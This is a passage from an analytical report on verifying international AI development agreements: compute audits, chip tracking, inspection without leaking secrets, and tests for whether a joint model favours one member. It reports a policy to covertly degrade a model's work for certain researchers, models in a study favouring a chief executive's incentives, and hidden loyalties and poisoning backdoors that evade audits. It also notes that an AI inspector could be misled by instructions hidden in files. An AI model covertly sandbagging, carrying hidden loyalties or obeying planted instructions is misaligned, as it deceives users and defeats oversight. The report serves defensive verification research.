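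The three layers that depend on people could provide some assurance soon. The technical layers can probably still be defeated until researchers make substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey by Scher and Thiergart, reaches a similar conclusion and adds that greater physical access can often make up for missing technology. For example, inspectors who live beside a data centre, count its chips and watch its doors need fewer sophisticated devices.

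Using several layers of verification also makes cheating harder, though perhaps by less than if the layers were independent. Three independent layers that each caught half of all violations would together catch 87.5%. But whistleblowing and interviews are not really independent, because a government can weaken both by staffing its secret project with a few loyal people.

### One declared training run

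Suppose that a company trains a model on 20,000 chips for 100 days and declares the run to inspectors. The chips have provided 2 million chip-days of computing, and the inspectors want to know whether all of it went into this model. They could check in five steps:

1. Declaration. The company reports its training code and data. The starting weights and the order of the data come from a random process that the inspectors can check, which makes a false record much harder to prepare.
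2. Logging. The company saves 2,000 checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model, and gives the inspectors a hash of each. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the file. Meanwhile, network taps and power meters make their own records.
3. Sampling. After the run, the inspectors pick some of the segments between neighbouring checkpoints at random. The company has already handed over the hashes, so it cannot adjust those segments without being caught.
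4. Repetition. A trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have vetted and jointly guard, loads the checkpoint at the start of each chosen segment and repeats the training.
5. Comparison. The inspectors compare the result with the company's next checkpoint.

The inspectors supply and operate the machines in the trusted cluster, so the company cannot rig the results. The company controls the cluster's connections to the outside and checks what leaves the building, so the inspectors cannot take the model with them. Oxford's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also describes a scheme built around a mutually verified data centre, with simple verification devices in ordinary ones.

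Repeating a run is easiest on the type of chip originally used, but Chinese inspectors might suspect that an American chip contained a hidden flaw that made false results look correct. They could ask the company to convert its code to run on chips they trusted. Simulating the original chips in software would take roughly 10,000 times as much computing, so it would work only for tiny samples.

Even an honest company's results may not match exactly when inspectors repeat its calculations. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for customers of commercial AI services that handles this with two tests. The hashes must match exactly, which shows that nobody has changed the recorded data, but the repeated calculations only have to agree within a set tolerance. Inspectors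 will accuse honest companies if the tolerance is too strict, and may accept a false result if it is too generous. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which the random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating, but testing of these methods has been limited.

Random sampling could also miss a record that is false in only a few places. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend adding tests that need little computing and can be run on every segment. For example, a model normally performs better on the data it has just trained on than on data from earlier in training, so inspectors can check whether each checkpoint shows this pattern.

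Repeating segments confirms that the declared run took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. For that, inspectors can calculate how much chip time the declared work should have taken:

chip time explained = declared operations ÷ (peak speed of a chip × utilisation).

Suppose that the company is honest, and that its chips have a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and ran at 40% of it. The run then used about 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The inspectors do not know the true utilisation, so they cautiously assume that the company could have reached 50%. At that rate, the run should have taken 1.6 million chip-days, which leaves 400,000 unexplained. At 50% utilisation, those would be enough for a secret run of 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

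A company could therefore hide a fairly large run by claiming that its engineers were inefficient, and an honest company could be wrongly suspected. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors estimate a realistic utilisation for each type of work, help companies reach it, and check whether the pattern of power use fits the declared program.

### How many servers to check

Inspectors cannot take apart every server in a large data centre to see whether somebody has tampered with it. Suppose that N servers include d altered ones, and that inspectors pick n at random. Each altered server has a 1 − n/N chance of not being picked, so the chance of missing all of them is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. If the inspectors accept a chance b of missing them all, they need to check

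n = N(1 − b^(1/d)).

If 20 of 1,000 servers have been altered and inspectors accept a 5% chance of missing them all, they need to check about 139 servers (n). If only one has been altered, they need to check 950. For large numbers of servers, n depends mainly on the share altered, so a data centre with 10,000 servers, 2% of them altered, would need only about 150 checks.

Random checks suit an agreement about large-scale training, because a single altered server, with perhaps eight chips, could not train a frontier model. They protect the joint project's weights much less well, as in the earlier example of altered devices.

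The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every altered server they examine. If they recognise only half, they need to check 278 servers instead of 139 to have the same chance of finding at least one of the 20. If only one server is altered, checking all 1,000 would give them a 50% chance of finding it. Better inspection equipment may therefore help more than a larger sample.

The same formula works for the training run. If the company spent a tenth of the time on secret work and invented 200 of the 2,000 segments to cover it, inspectors who repeated 30 segments would catch it 95% of the time. Each segment represents 1,000 chip-days, so a trusted cluster with 1,000 similar chips would need 30 days. Saving checkpoints ten times as often would cut this to three days, because the inspectors would still need to repeat only about 30 segments and each would be a tenth as long. But the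 company would have to store 20,000 checkpoints, which would take up at least 40,000 terabytes for a model with a trillion weights.

### Pilots in 2026

Engineers have started to build parts of such a system. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, has put monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* says that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

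Lucid's arrangement is the more convincing of the two because the company does not decide how outsiders test its equipment. But Amodo's account gives no results for either project, and both organisations stand to benefit from the field's success.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) tests whether the electric current supplied to a chip can confirm what its owner says it is doing. The measurements come from an H200 and sensors that Amodo provided. A related set of recordings covers training, answering queries and non-AI work, and includes training hidden within periods that the owner had declared as answering queries. Hidden training is the right thing to test for a treaty, because a cheat would try to make forbidden work look permitted. But one chip in a laboratory is much easier to study than thousands of chips in a data centre whose owner is trying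 to mislead the inspectors.

Another approach is to slow forbidden training rather than try to recognise it. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. If each chip produced 1,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, a group would send out about half a megabyte of text a second, well under a limit of 10 megabytes a second. But if the groups tried to train a trillion-weight model together, sending a single two-terabyte update at that limit would take more than two days, and training normally needs many thousands of updates.

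Tests by MIRI, reported in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, support the idea that limiting bandwidth between chips can hinder training while allowing ordinary use. Amodo has built a prototype. The method is one of the more practical options because it needs no access to the owner's code. It will work less well if developers learn to train models with much less communication between chips.

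Researchers have also designed ways to combine these tools. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that captures the traffic entering and leaving a cluster for later checks. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* adds repeated computation on several kinds of trusted machine, so inspectors need not rely on one maker's chips. It also includes memory wiping. Baker and colleagues describe a similar check, in which inspectors fill a cluster's memory with random data and then ask for it back. If a server with 640 gigabytes of memory returns 630 gigabytes correctly, it has only 10 gigabytes left to hide a model.

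All these tools have to be attached to known hardware. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum version of the network-tap proposal, treats secret data centres as outside its scope and calls the solutions to that problem "more politics-shaped than they are technology-shaped".

### The size of a hidden training run

How easily inspectors could find a secret data centre depends on how large it has to be. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half the size at which MacAskill's plan would require permission, would take 6.4 × 10^19 operations a second to finish in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). An H100 running at 40% of its peak performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so the run would need about 160,000 of them.

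If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the site draws about 240 megawatts, roughly as much as 200,000 American homes use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) assumes about 10 megawatts for 10,000 chips, which would give 160 megawatts. Either amount of power use would be hard to hide.

Such a run becomes easier to hide as researchers find more efficient ways to train. In the earlier example, the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months, so efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.8 each year. The table shows what a hidden project would need to match the same model if efficiency grew by a factor of 3 or 6 each year.

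| | 3 times a year | 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 160,000 chips, 240 MW | 160,000 chips, 240 MW |
| After one year | 54,000 chips, 80 MW | 27,000 chips, 40 MW |
| After two years | 18,000 chips, 27 MW | 4,500 chips, 7 MW |

These figures apply if the project keeps using H100s. The power needed would probably fall faster with newer chips, which do more work for the same electricity. A government could also spread the run over 360 days. At today's efficiency, the run would then need only 40,000 chips and 60 megawatts, but inspectors would have four times as long to find it.

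How much this matters depends on what the members fear. If they mainly want to stop a secret project from overtaking the joint one, the risk depends on the difference in compute between the two. A hidden site with 5,000 chips remains far behind a joint project with 500,000 unless its scientists have much better methods. If members fear a particular ability, such as designing a biological weapon, the joint project's lead does not help, because the hidden project only has to develop that ability. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep an ability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to gain time for governments to prepare defences.

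### Chip registers, power use and satellite images

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: controlling the chips in monitored sites, bringing new chips into those sites, and finding existing chips elsewhere. They compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that most of the attention went to the first task. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings to check.

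The register described earlier, which tracks chips from the factory, is probably the best source of evidence. Few companies make AI chips, only three make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and TSMC does most of the advanced packaging that joins the parts together. If governments tracked every new chip, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. If tracking failed, governments could halt production as a last resort.

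Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or to owners that Epoch could not identify. The hidden run described above would need only 5% of those.

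Knowing who owns a chip also does not show where it is. Epoch had located only about 15% of the chips. It used public sources and looked only for large data centres, so governments with inspectors and intelligence agencies could do better.

If the register captured all new chips, the hidden stock could not grow and would shrink as chips wore out. But training methods improve faster than chips wear out. If 10% of the hidden chips failed each year while training efficiency tripled, the stock would still become 2.7 times as useful every year. A small stock that inspectors miss may later become dangerous, so the first search has to be thorough.

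Chips might also be able to prove their location. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that answer signed messages from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from less than 150 kilometres away. Governments may find this easier to accept because it reveals only the general area. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could answer from somewhere else, and chips without the feature would not answer.

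Power records help narrow the search. Few buildings draw 240 megawatts, so inspectors could ask the owner of each one what it is for. But many factories draw 7 megawatts, and a government could supply power to a secret site without reporting it. High power use is therefore a reason to inspect a building, but it does not show that the building contains AI chips.

Satellites can help to identify data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts. At 1.5 kilowatts a chip, the hidden run would need less power than that after about 21 months if efficiency improved sixfold each year, or after about three years if it tripled each year. Satellites would work less well against a site that a government had disguised or put underground.

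For this reason, Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections of suspected sites as supplements to the six layers. They also point out that hiding a data centre may require specialist builders and more accomplices. Satellites can therefore help even if they never photograph the site, by forcing the cheat to involve people who might talk.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The strictest detailed proposal is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its executive council. Each could use its own intelligence agencies to check on the other. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and allow smaller runs without permission.

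Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a monitored site. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a single unmonitored group could not quickly break the ban. But it could reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so its owners could carry out runs that needed approval without inspectors noticing.

The table shows what a 90-day run would need at each limit, using the same assumptions as before.

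| Training run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP, where MacAskill's plan requires permission | 320,000 | 480 MW |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the hidden run above | 160,000 | 240 MW |
| 10^24 FLOP, where MIRI's draft bans training | 320 | 0.5 MW |
| 10^22 FLOP, where MIRI's draft requires approval | 3 | 5 kW |

MIRI's ban would therefore cover runs that satellites and power records would almost certainly miss, and runs much smaller than those Baker and colleagues designed their layers to catch. The earlier example of an honest company left room for an unexplained run 17 times MIRI's limit. Even a group of 128 chips with slow outside connections could reach 10^24 FLOP by itself in about seven and a half months.

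MIRI's researchers chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think a mistake could lead to human extinction. The limit is slightly below the compute used for some near-frontier models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The researchers believe the agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it when the draft appeared, but accept that progress in AI could weaken it. Their confidence depends on the coalition finding nearly every chip, because the ban would be very hard to enforce on the chips it missed.

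Scher worked on both the draft and the earlier survey. Both rely more on tracking chips than on searching for secret buildings, and both use inspectors where technology is not ready. The draft's limit of 16 chips would also cover the small linked data centres that the survey warned about. The survey compares verification methods without choosing a complete agreement, whereas the draft proposes a particular halt that governments would have to accept along with its drawbacks, including the loss of America's lead.

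The draft would also restrict research, because better algorithms could make small training runs dangerous. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways of checking such restrictions, including some aimed at covert projects. Checking research would be harder than checking chips, since a few scientists can work on an algorithm without a large data centre. A joint project whose members only wanted to prevent a rival from catching up could set a higher compute limit and might need fewer restrictions on research. Its inspectors would then have fewer sites to visit and fewer scientists to question.

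## Inspecting without giving away secrets

An inspector who looks closely enough at a data centre to rule out cheating may also learn how to copy its work or attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem is the main obstacle to arms control. They examine Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

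### When no level of inspection works

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might secretly arm while another monitors it. Inspectors must have a good enough chance of detecting cheating to deter it. But they must not learn so much that their own government would rather use the information to attack or build up its forces than keep the agreement.

A simplified example shows how these requirements can conflict. Let p be the chance that inspectors detect a violation, which rises as they get more access. Suppose that cheating gains a state 60 if it goes undetected and costs it 40 if inspectors catch it. Cheating does not pay if

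40p > 60(1 − p),

so p must be above 60%. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 20 to the inspecting state, and that what its inspectors learn would be worth 30p to it in a conflict. That state keeps the agreement only while 30p is less than 20, so p must be below 67%. Any level of access that puts p between 60% and 67% would work. But if the information were worth 40p, p would have to be below 50%, and no level of inspection would satisfy both states.

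Coe and Vaynman find that if inspection revealed only whether a state was cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The state could keep opening up to inspectors until they were almost certain to detect any cheating. Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that inspection costs little and that inspectors rarely suspect an honest state. The second assumption is doubtful for AI, because an honest company can have a lot of chip time it cannot explain.

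The historical cases fit the theory fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could easily count large ships that took years to build. They never agreed on limits for armies and air forces, which would have needed inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how far its military stocks had run down.

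In the talks that led to the INF Treaty, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept them at its own secret plants. American officials settled for watching one factory, using a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors in Iraq because he feared that what they learned would help his enemies overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he still had banned weapons. An AI inspectorate could make the same mistake if it treated every refusal of access as evidence of a violation.

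The trade-off may not explain every success or failure. Uncertainty caused by domestic politics, such as a change of leader, can also make agreements possible, according to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

### What an AI inspector might learn

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst when the restricted activity closely resembles civilian work and takes place near other secrets. Both are often true of AI. Vaynman and Volpe note in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states do not want to give up the civilian ones. A single data centre, for example, might serve banks, hospitals and an army.

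Training methods are the hardest secret to protect, because an inspector can simply remember them. A method that halved the compute needed for training would help a rival as much as doubling its chips. Someone who learns how a warhead works still needs plutonium to build one, but an AI company with enough chips could use a stolen method in its next training run.

Nobody can memorise a trillion model weights, but an inspector's monitoring device might copy them. Inspectors would also learn where a site's power and cooling equipment is, which would help anyone planning to sabotage or bomb the site.

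These risks would affect the two powers differently. The country with the better models has more methods to lose, while the weaker country may worry more about attack. Members could reduce the risk for both by training frontier models in buildings not used for military or unrelated commercial work. They could also limit inspections to large data centres. Baker and colleagues recommend a similar limit because broader verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate too much power.

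### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets inspectors enter a suspected site under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. This is called managed access. A member can request a "challenge inspection" of another member, which works roughly as follows:

1. The OPCW sends a team with no citizens of either country. The host learns which site they want to see at least 12 hours before they arrive in the country.
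2. Within 12 hours of their arrival, the host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site. The inspectors take over this job when they reach the perimeter.
3. The two sides negotiate access, and inspectors start with the least intrusive methods they consider adequate. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to whether banned substances are present. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings instead of seeing them all.
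4. The host must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.
5. Wherever the host restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is hiding nothing forbidden. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look in from a doorway.

The last rule stops a host from using secrecy as a complete excuse. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so it is hard to know how well the procedure would work against a determined cheat.

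Much of this would suit a data centre. The host could cover its cabling and turn off its screens while inspectors counted chips. Letting inspectors enter only some rooms, but choose which ones, would also protect many secrets while making violations only modestly harder to detect. If 5 of a site's 50 halls held forbidden equipment and inspectors chose 10 at random, they would have a 69% chance of entering at least one of the 5, and the other 40 halls would stay closed.

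The deadlines would have to be much shorter. With the minimum notice, a host could have five days before inspectors entered. It would struggle to move 100,000 chips out unseen in that time, but it could easily delete a model. The convention also exempts people leaving the site from searches, so somebody could carry a copy of the weights out.

### A green light or a red one

Some objects are too secret for inspectors to examine even briefly. A nuclear warhead, for example, gives off radiation that can reveal how much plutonium it contains and how the plutonium is arranged. Engineers have therefore developed information barriers, which take a sensitive measurement, compare it with an agreed standard and show inspectors only whether the object passes.

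*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes a June 2009 exercise in which the two countries tested a way to inspect without giving away secrets. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played a country dismantling a bomb, and British experts played the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium.

The device measured the energies of the gamma rays coming from a sealed container. It showed a green light if they matched the declared material and a red light if they did not, then deleted the data. The inspectors used it four times and got a green light each time. The hosts supplied all the equipment for the secure area, took the measurements under the inspectors' supervision and read the inspectors' notes before they left.

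Both teams were highly confident in the result, but the exercise exposed some practical problems. The inspectors sometimes outnumbered the hosts' staff, so they could have taken measurements unobserved. Some seals peeled off the painted walls. The hosts also realised that several harmless answers might reveal a secret when combined.

The most serious difficulty was that a green light could not prove that the object in the container had ever been a real bomb. It showed only that the container held the expected material. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the "initialization problem", and it would arise for AI too. A device might confirm that a server held the model the company had declared, but the company could still have a better, undeclared model.

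### Making a device that both sides can trust

An information barrier has to satisfy both the inspected side and the inspectors. *Information barriers and authentication* (2001), a conference paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, explains that the device must not release secrets to the inspectors, who must still be convinced that its display reflects the real measurement.

A barrier that hides the host's data from inspectors also makes it easier for the host to hide cheating. *Challenge Measurements for Authentication* (2009) describes a "hidden switch" that the host could use to make the inspection device give a false result. The inspectors could look for a switch by taking the device apart after using it, but by then it has handled the host's secrets and could reveal them.

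Choosing at random among identical devices reduces this problem. The two sides design the device together, and the host makes, say, ten copies and checks that none can leak secrets. The inspectors then pick one for the measurement and four to take home and dismantle. The other five remain under joint seal as spares. The host always keeps control of the device that takes the measurement, so the inspectors take home only devices that have never handled anything secret.

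To succeed, a cheating host needs the inspectors to use an altered copy without dismantling another one. If it alters two of the ten, the chance of this is

2/10 × 70/126 ≈ 11%.

If the host alters two of the ten copies, the chance that the inspectors use an altered one is 2/10. They can choose four of the remaining nine to dismantle in 126 ways, 70 of which avoid the other altered copy. Altering two copies gives the host its best chance of success, but also a 67% chance that the inspectors dismantle at least one of them. If the host alters all ten, the inspectors are certain to dismantle an altered copy.

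The calculation assumes that inspectors can recognise a switch when they see it, and that nobody can alter the chosen device before it takes the measurement. The first assumption is doubtful for modern chips, which contain billions of transistors. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* proposes that the host supply the hardware that handles the secret data and the inspectors supply the software that runs on it.

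*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes a prototype built around an Apple IIe home computer. The prototype could detect subtle differences in radiation within two to three minutes. The computer's processor has only about 4,200 transistors, and the people who designed it in the 1970s had no reason to plant a switch for use in warhead inspections. A processor this simple could also compare short fingerprints of AI models and turn on a light to show the result. But the Apple IIe's processor runs at about a million cycles a second, so reading two terabytes of weights would take it 23 days even at one byte per cycle.

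Kütt and Glaser also report that nearly 30 years of research had not produced an information barrier that both hosts and inspectors would accept. AI inspectors may therefore wait a long time for a fully trusted device, even though the principle is simple.

Physicists have also tried to hide a warhead's design without relying on electronics. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* reports an experiment that passes neutrons through both the tested object and a filter. Inspectors see only the combined effect, which can show whether the object matches a genuine warhead without revealing much about its design. Cryptography can similarly hide some of a program's contents while inspectors check it.

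### Commitments before an inspection

A cryptographic commitment lets a company fix a record now and reveal it later. The company combines the record m with a long random number r and gives inspectors a hash of the two,

c = H(m, r).

The hash does not reveal the record, and the company cannot in practice find a different record that produces the same hash. When the company later hands over the record m and the random number r, the inspectors recalculate the hash and check that it equals c. The random number prevents rivals from guessing the record. Without it, if m were one of only 1,000 possible chip counts, a rival could hash all 1,000 and see which one matched.

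A company can also combine the hashes of many documents in pairs, and repeat this with the results until a single hash covers them all. With 2,000 documents, it can prove that one of them was in the original set by revealing that document and about 11 hashes, while keeping the other documents secret. Inspectors can therefore choose which records to read after the company has committed to all of them.

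Commitments might also make governments less afraid of giving an enemy a list of targets. A government with 400 data centres could commit to each address separately, and inspectors could choose 30 for it to reveal. If the inspectors later suspected another building, they would ask the government to reveal the matching entry. If the government could not, the inspectors would have found an undeclared site. Satellites can already spot the largest data centres, so this method would mainly protect smaller ones.

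However, a company can commit to a false record from the start, so inspectors would still need sensors, repeated calculations or witnesses to check it.

### Testing secret models

A trusted cluster that both sides guard would let inspectors' programs read a company's code and weights, but only agreed results would leave the building. A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit of information. Two terabytes of weights contain 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so nobody could extract a whole model through such answers. But 256 answers could reveal a 256-bit encryption key, and one well-chosen question might reveal whether the company used a particular training method. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the questions as well as the form of the answers.

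Chips with confidential computing would add further protection by keeping data encrypted outside a protected area and letting outsiders check which program is running inside it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that one country could use this to test another's model. Only code that both had approved would run, and neither would see the other's sensitive data. The chip could also help confirm that the tested weights were those the developer had trained or deployed. The main weakness is that a government with physical access to a chip may be able to break its protections, so confidential computing would be more useful inside a trusted cluster than in a building that only the host guards.

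An AI inspector could check much more than a fixed test could. The two sides would first agree on a model and its instructions, then test it on harmless files and on files in which they had planted violations. Inside the trusted cluster, it would read the company's code, records and messages, and choose its conclusion from a short list. The two sides would then wipe or destroy every drive it had used, to erase its memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says a mutually trusted AI system could check complex properties without revealing anything else, but only if AI technology develops favourably.

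An AI inspector would be hard to trust. If the inspected company can study the inspector beforehand, it may learn how to mislead it, perhaps by hiding instructions in the company's files, but without that access the company has to trust whoever built the inspector. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, members would also want to keep the inspector off any outside network.

*Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* proposes a compromise in which a neural network analyses encrypted measurements of a warhead. An independent authority owns the network. The host and the inspector can both test it, but they get too little access to search freely for its weaknesses. The same division of roles could work for AI inspections, but both powers would have to trust the authority, and reading a company's files is a far broader task than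 recognising a warhead's radiation.

### Who could see what

A joint project could combine these methods by giving each group only the information it needs:

| Group | What it could see | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Member governments | Votes, spending, chip counts, test results and inspectors' findings | Readable weights and training code |
| Project scientists | Code and data for their own part of the work | Most of the other parts, and any copy of the weights outside project machines |
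| Inspectors | Chips, records, sensor readings and agreed answers about the code and weights | Code or weights that they could take home |
| The public | Rules, votes, total compute, summaries of safety tests and proven violations | Weights, dangerous test results and detailed plans of the sites |

The division between governments and scientists would be hard to maintain, because most scientists would be citizens of member countries, whose governments might press them for information. A few people would also have to understand the whole training process to notice tampering, and each member would want some of its own citizens among them.

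If nine members each chose two people, 18 people would have full access. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of leaking something important in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 9%. With 500 people it would be 92%. But fewer people with full access would mean fewer potential whistleblowers. If someone had tampered with the model and each person had a 1% chance of noticing and reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 99% with 500 people and 17% with 18.

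The project could avoid much of this problem by making the 18 people full-time auditors. If each had a 10% chance of finding the tampering, there would be an 85% chance that at least one of them would find it.

### Openness and theft

Publishing the model weights would remove much of the need for secrecy. Researchers everywhere could check the model for hidden loyalties, and no host would gain a monopoly by seizing the data centre. But publishing them would also give the model to criminals and hostile governments. Publishing the training methods would help secret rival projects, which would then need fewer chips.

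Openness about the inspections themselves would be much less risky. Kütt and Glaser published the circuit diagrams for their prototype's detector cards, and the designs and software of the British-Norwegian device are also public. An AI inspectorate could publish the designs of its devices too, so that engineers in any country could look for hidden switches. It would have to keep its test questions and choice of sites secret until it used them, so that a cheat could not prepare for them.

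The project could also publish its training methods after a delay of perhaps two or three years, by which time other developers may have discovered many of them on their own. Outside scientists could then look for mistakes the project missed, though probably too late to stop the release of a faulty model. A method that could still help someone build a dangerous model with only a few chips should stay secret for longer.

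## Testing whether the joint model favours one member

Even if inspectors confirm that an international project trained the declared model on the declared data, and members vote fairly on every step, the finished model could still favour one member. If an engineer slipped altered documents into the training data, accurate logs would include those documents, and repeating the training run would reproduce their effect.

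A hidden loyalty of this kind is sabotage, and the other members have to find it before they can respond. A model may also favour a member openly, because its written rules or its training data reflect that member's values. Members can see those rules, so they can negotiate over this kind of favouritism.

### Disputes about the model's values

A model's specification is the developer's written description of how the model should behave, including which requests it should refuse and how it should handle political disputes. Developers use it to write and grade example answers during training.

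The United States and China would disagree about much of it. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", while an American executive order of July 2025 directed federal agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. No plain answer about the status of Taiwan would satisfy both governments. MacAskill's plan would set limits on the model's values by a two-thirds vote, but that would not make the losing side trust the model.

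Members could agree on a short common core of rules, for example that the model accepts shutdown and does equally good work for every member. Each government could then add its own rules on political topics for users at home. Adding these as written instructions would be safer than using separate training, because separate training would give every government a chance to plant a loyalty in the model.

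Training data can bias a model towards one member without anybody intending it. A model trained on far more American than Chinese text may describe a trade dispute the way American sources do. Members could negotiate the mix of languages and sources, but they would still have to test the model's answers.

The specification should also require the joint model to refuse openly when it won't help properly, rather than do worse work without saying so. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and said it would deliberately degrade the model's performance for people using it to develop frontier AI, in ways they could not see. It then backed down, according to the press report *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Under that policy, a researcher who got a poor answer could not have known whether it was deliberate, though this was not a hidden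 loyalty, because Anthropic had announced the policy.

Testers can compare the joint model's behaviour with a clear specification, though a model that departs from it may not have been sabotaged. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models in 5,757 trials, asking them to recommend investments for a fictional company. The models favoured investments that suited the chief executive's personal incentives, even at the company's expense, although nobody had trained them to. A joint model might similarly favour whichever official it reported to. Testers would therefore need to check whether it also favoured officials from other countries when it reported to them.

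### Reviewing the training data

A saboteur may need to alter very little data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. About 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour at every size, even though the larger models were trained on far more clean data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data.

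Anthropic cautions that the experiment covered only simple, low-stakes behaviours. A loyalty that affects a model's judgement across many subjects might take more documents to instil, and frontier models have many more than 13 billion weights. Still, members could not assume that the size of the training data would protect them.

The altered documents made up only 0.00016% of the data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*. If all documents were the same length, reviewers would have to read about 1.9 million chosen at random to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one altered document.

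An AI reviewer could read everything, but false alarms would be a problem. At that proportion, there would be 250 altered documents among about 156 million. If the reviewer flagged 90% of the altered documents and 1% of the innocent ones, it would flag 225 altered documents and nearly 1.6 million innocent ones. People checking its work would find one real case in about every 7,000 flagged documents.

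Reviewers could more easily check the smaller datasets that developers use late in training to shape how a model behaves, because they could read much of the material closely. Members could require staff from two countries to approve each new batch and record where it came from. The web pages used earlier in training are harder to control, since anybody can publish one. Finding an altered page would not show which government, if any, was responsible.

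### What auditors found with different access

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether auditors could find an objective planted in a model. One group trained the model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Four other teams, who did not know this, then investigated it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

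The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and examined the model's internals with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into patterns people can try to label. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking the model about its objective never worked under realistic conditions. The exercise strongly suggests that access matters, but it involved one model and four teams. The training data also included documents about the flaws, so the objective may have been easier to trace than a careful saboteur's work.

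Lamerton and Roger studied a case closer to what members of a joint project would fear. They trained three versions of the open model Qwen-2.5 to favour a particular politician, to the point of encouraging violence, but only in narrow circumstances. The models showed this loyalty in about 70% of the conversations meant to bring it out, and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without those circumstances. In ordinary use they behaved almost exactly as before.

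The auditors in this study could see only the models' replies. Their standard techniques never exposed the loyalty if they did not know which politician was involved, even when they knew what circumstances triggered it. When they knew the name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of attempts. In three other models, whose training data contained a smaller share of loyal examples, the figure was 3% or less.

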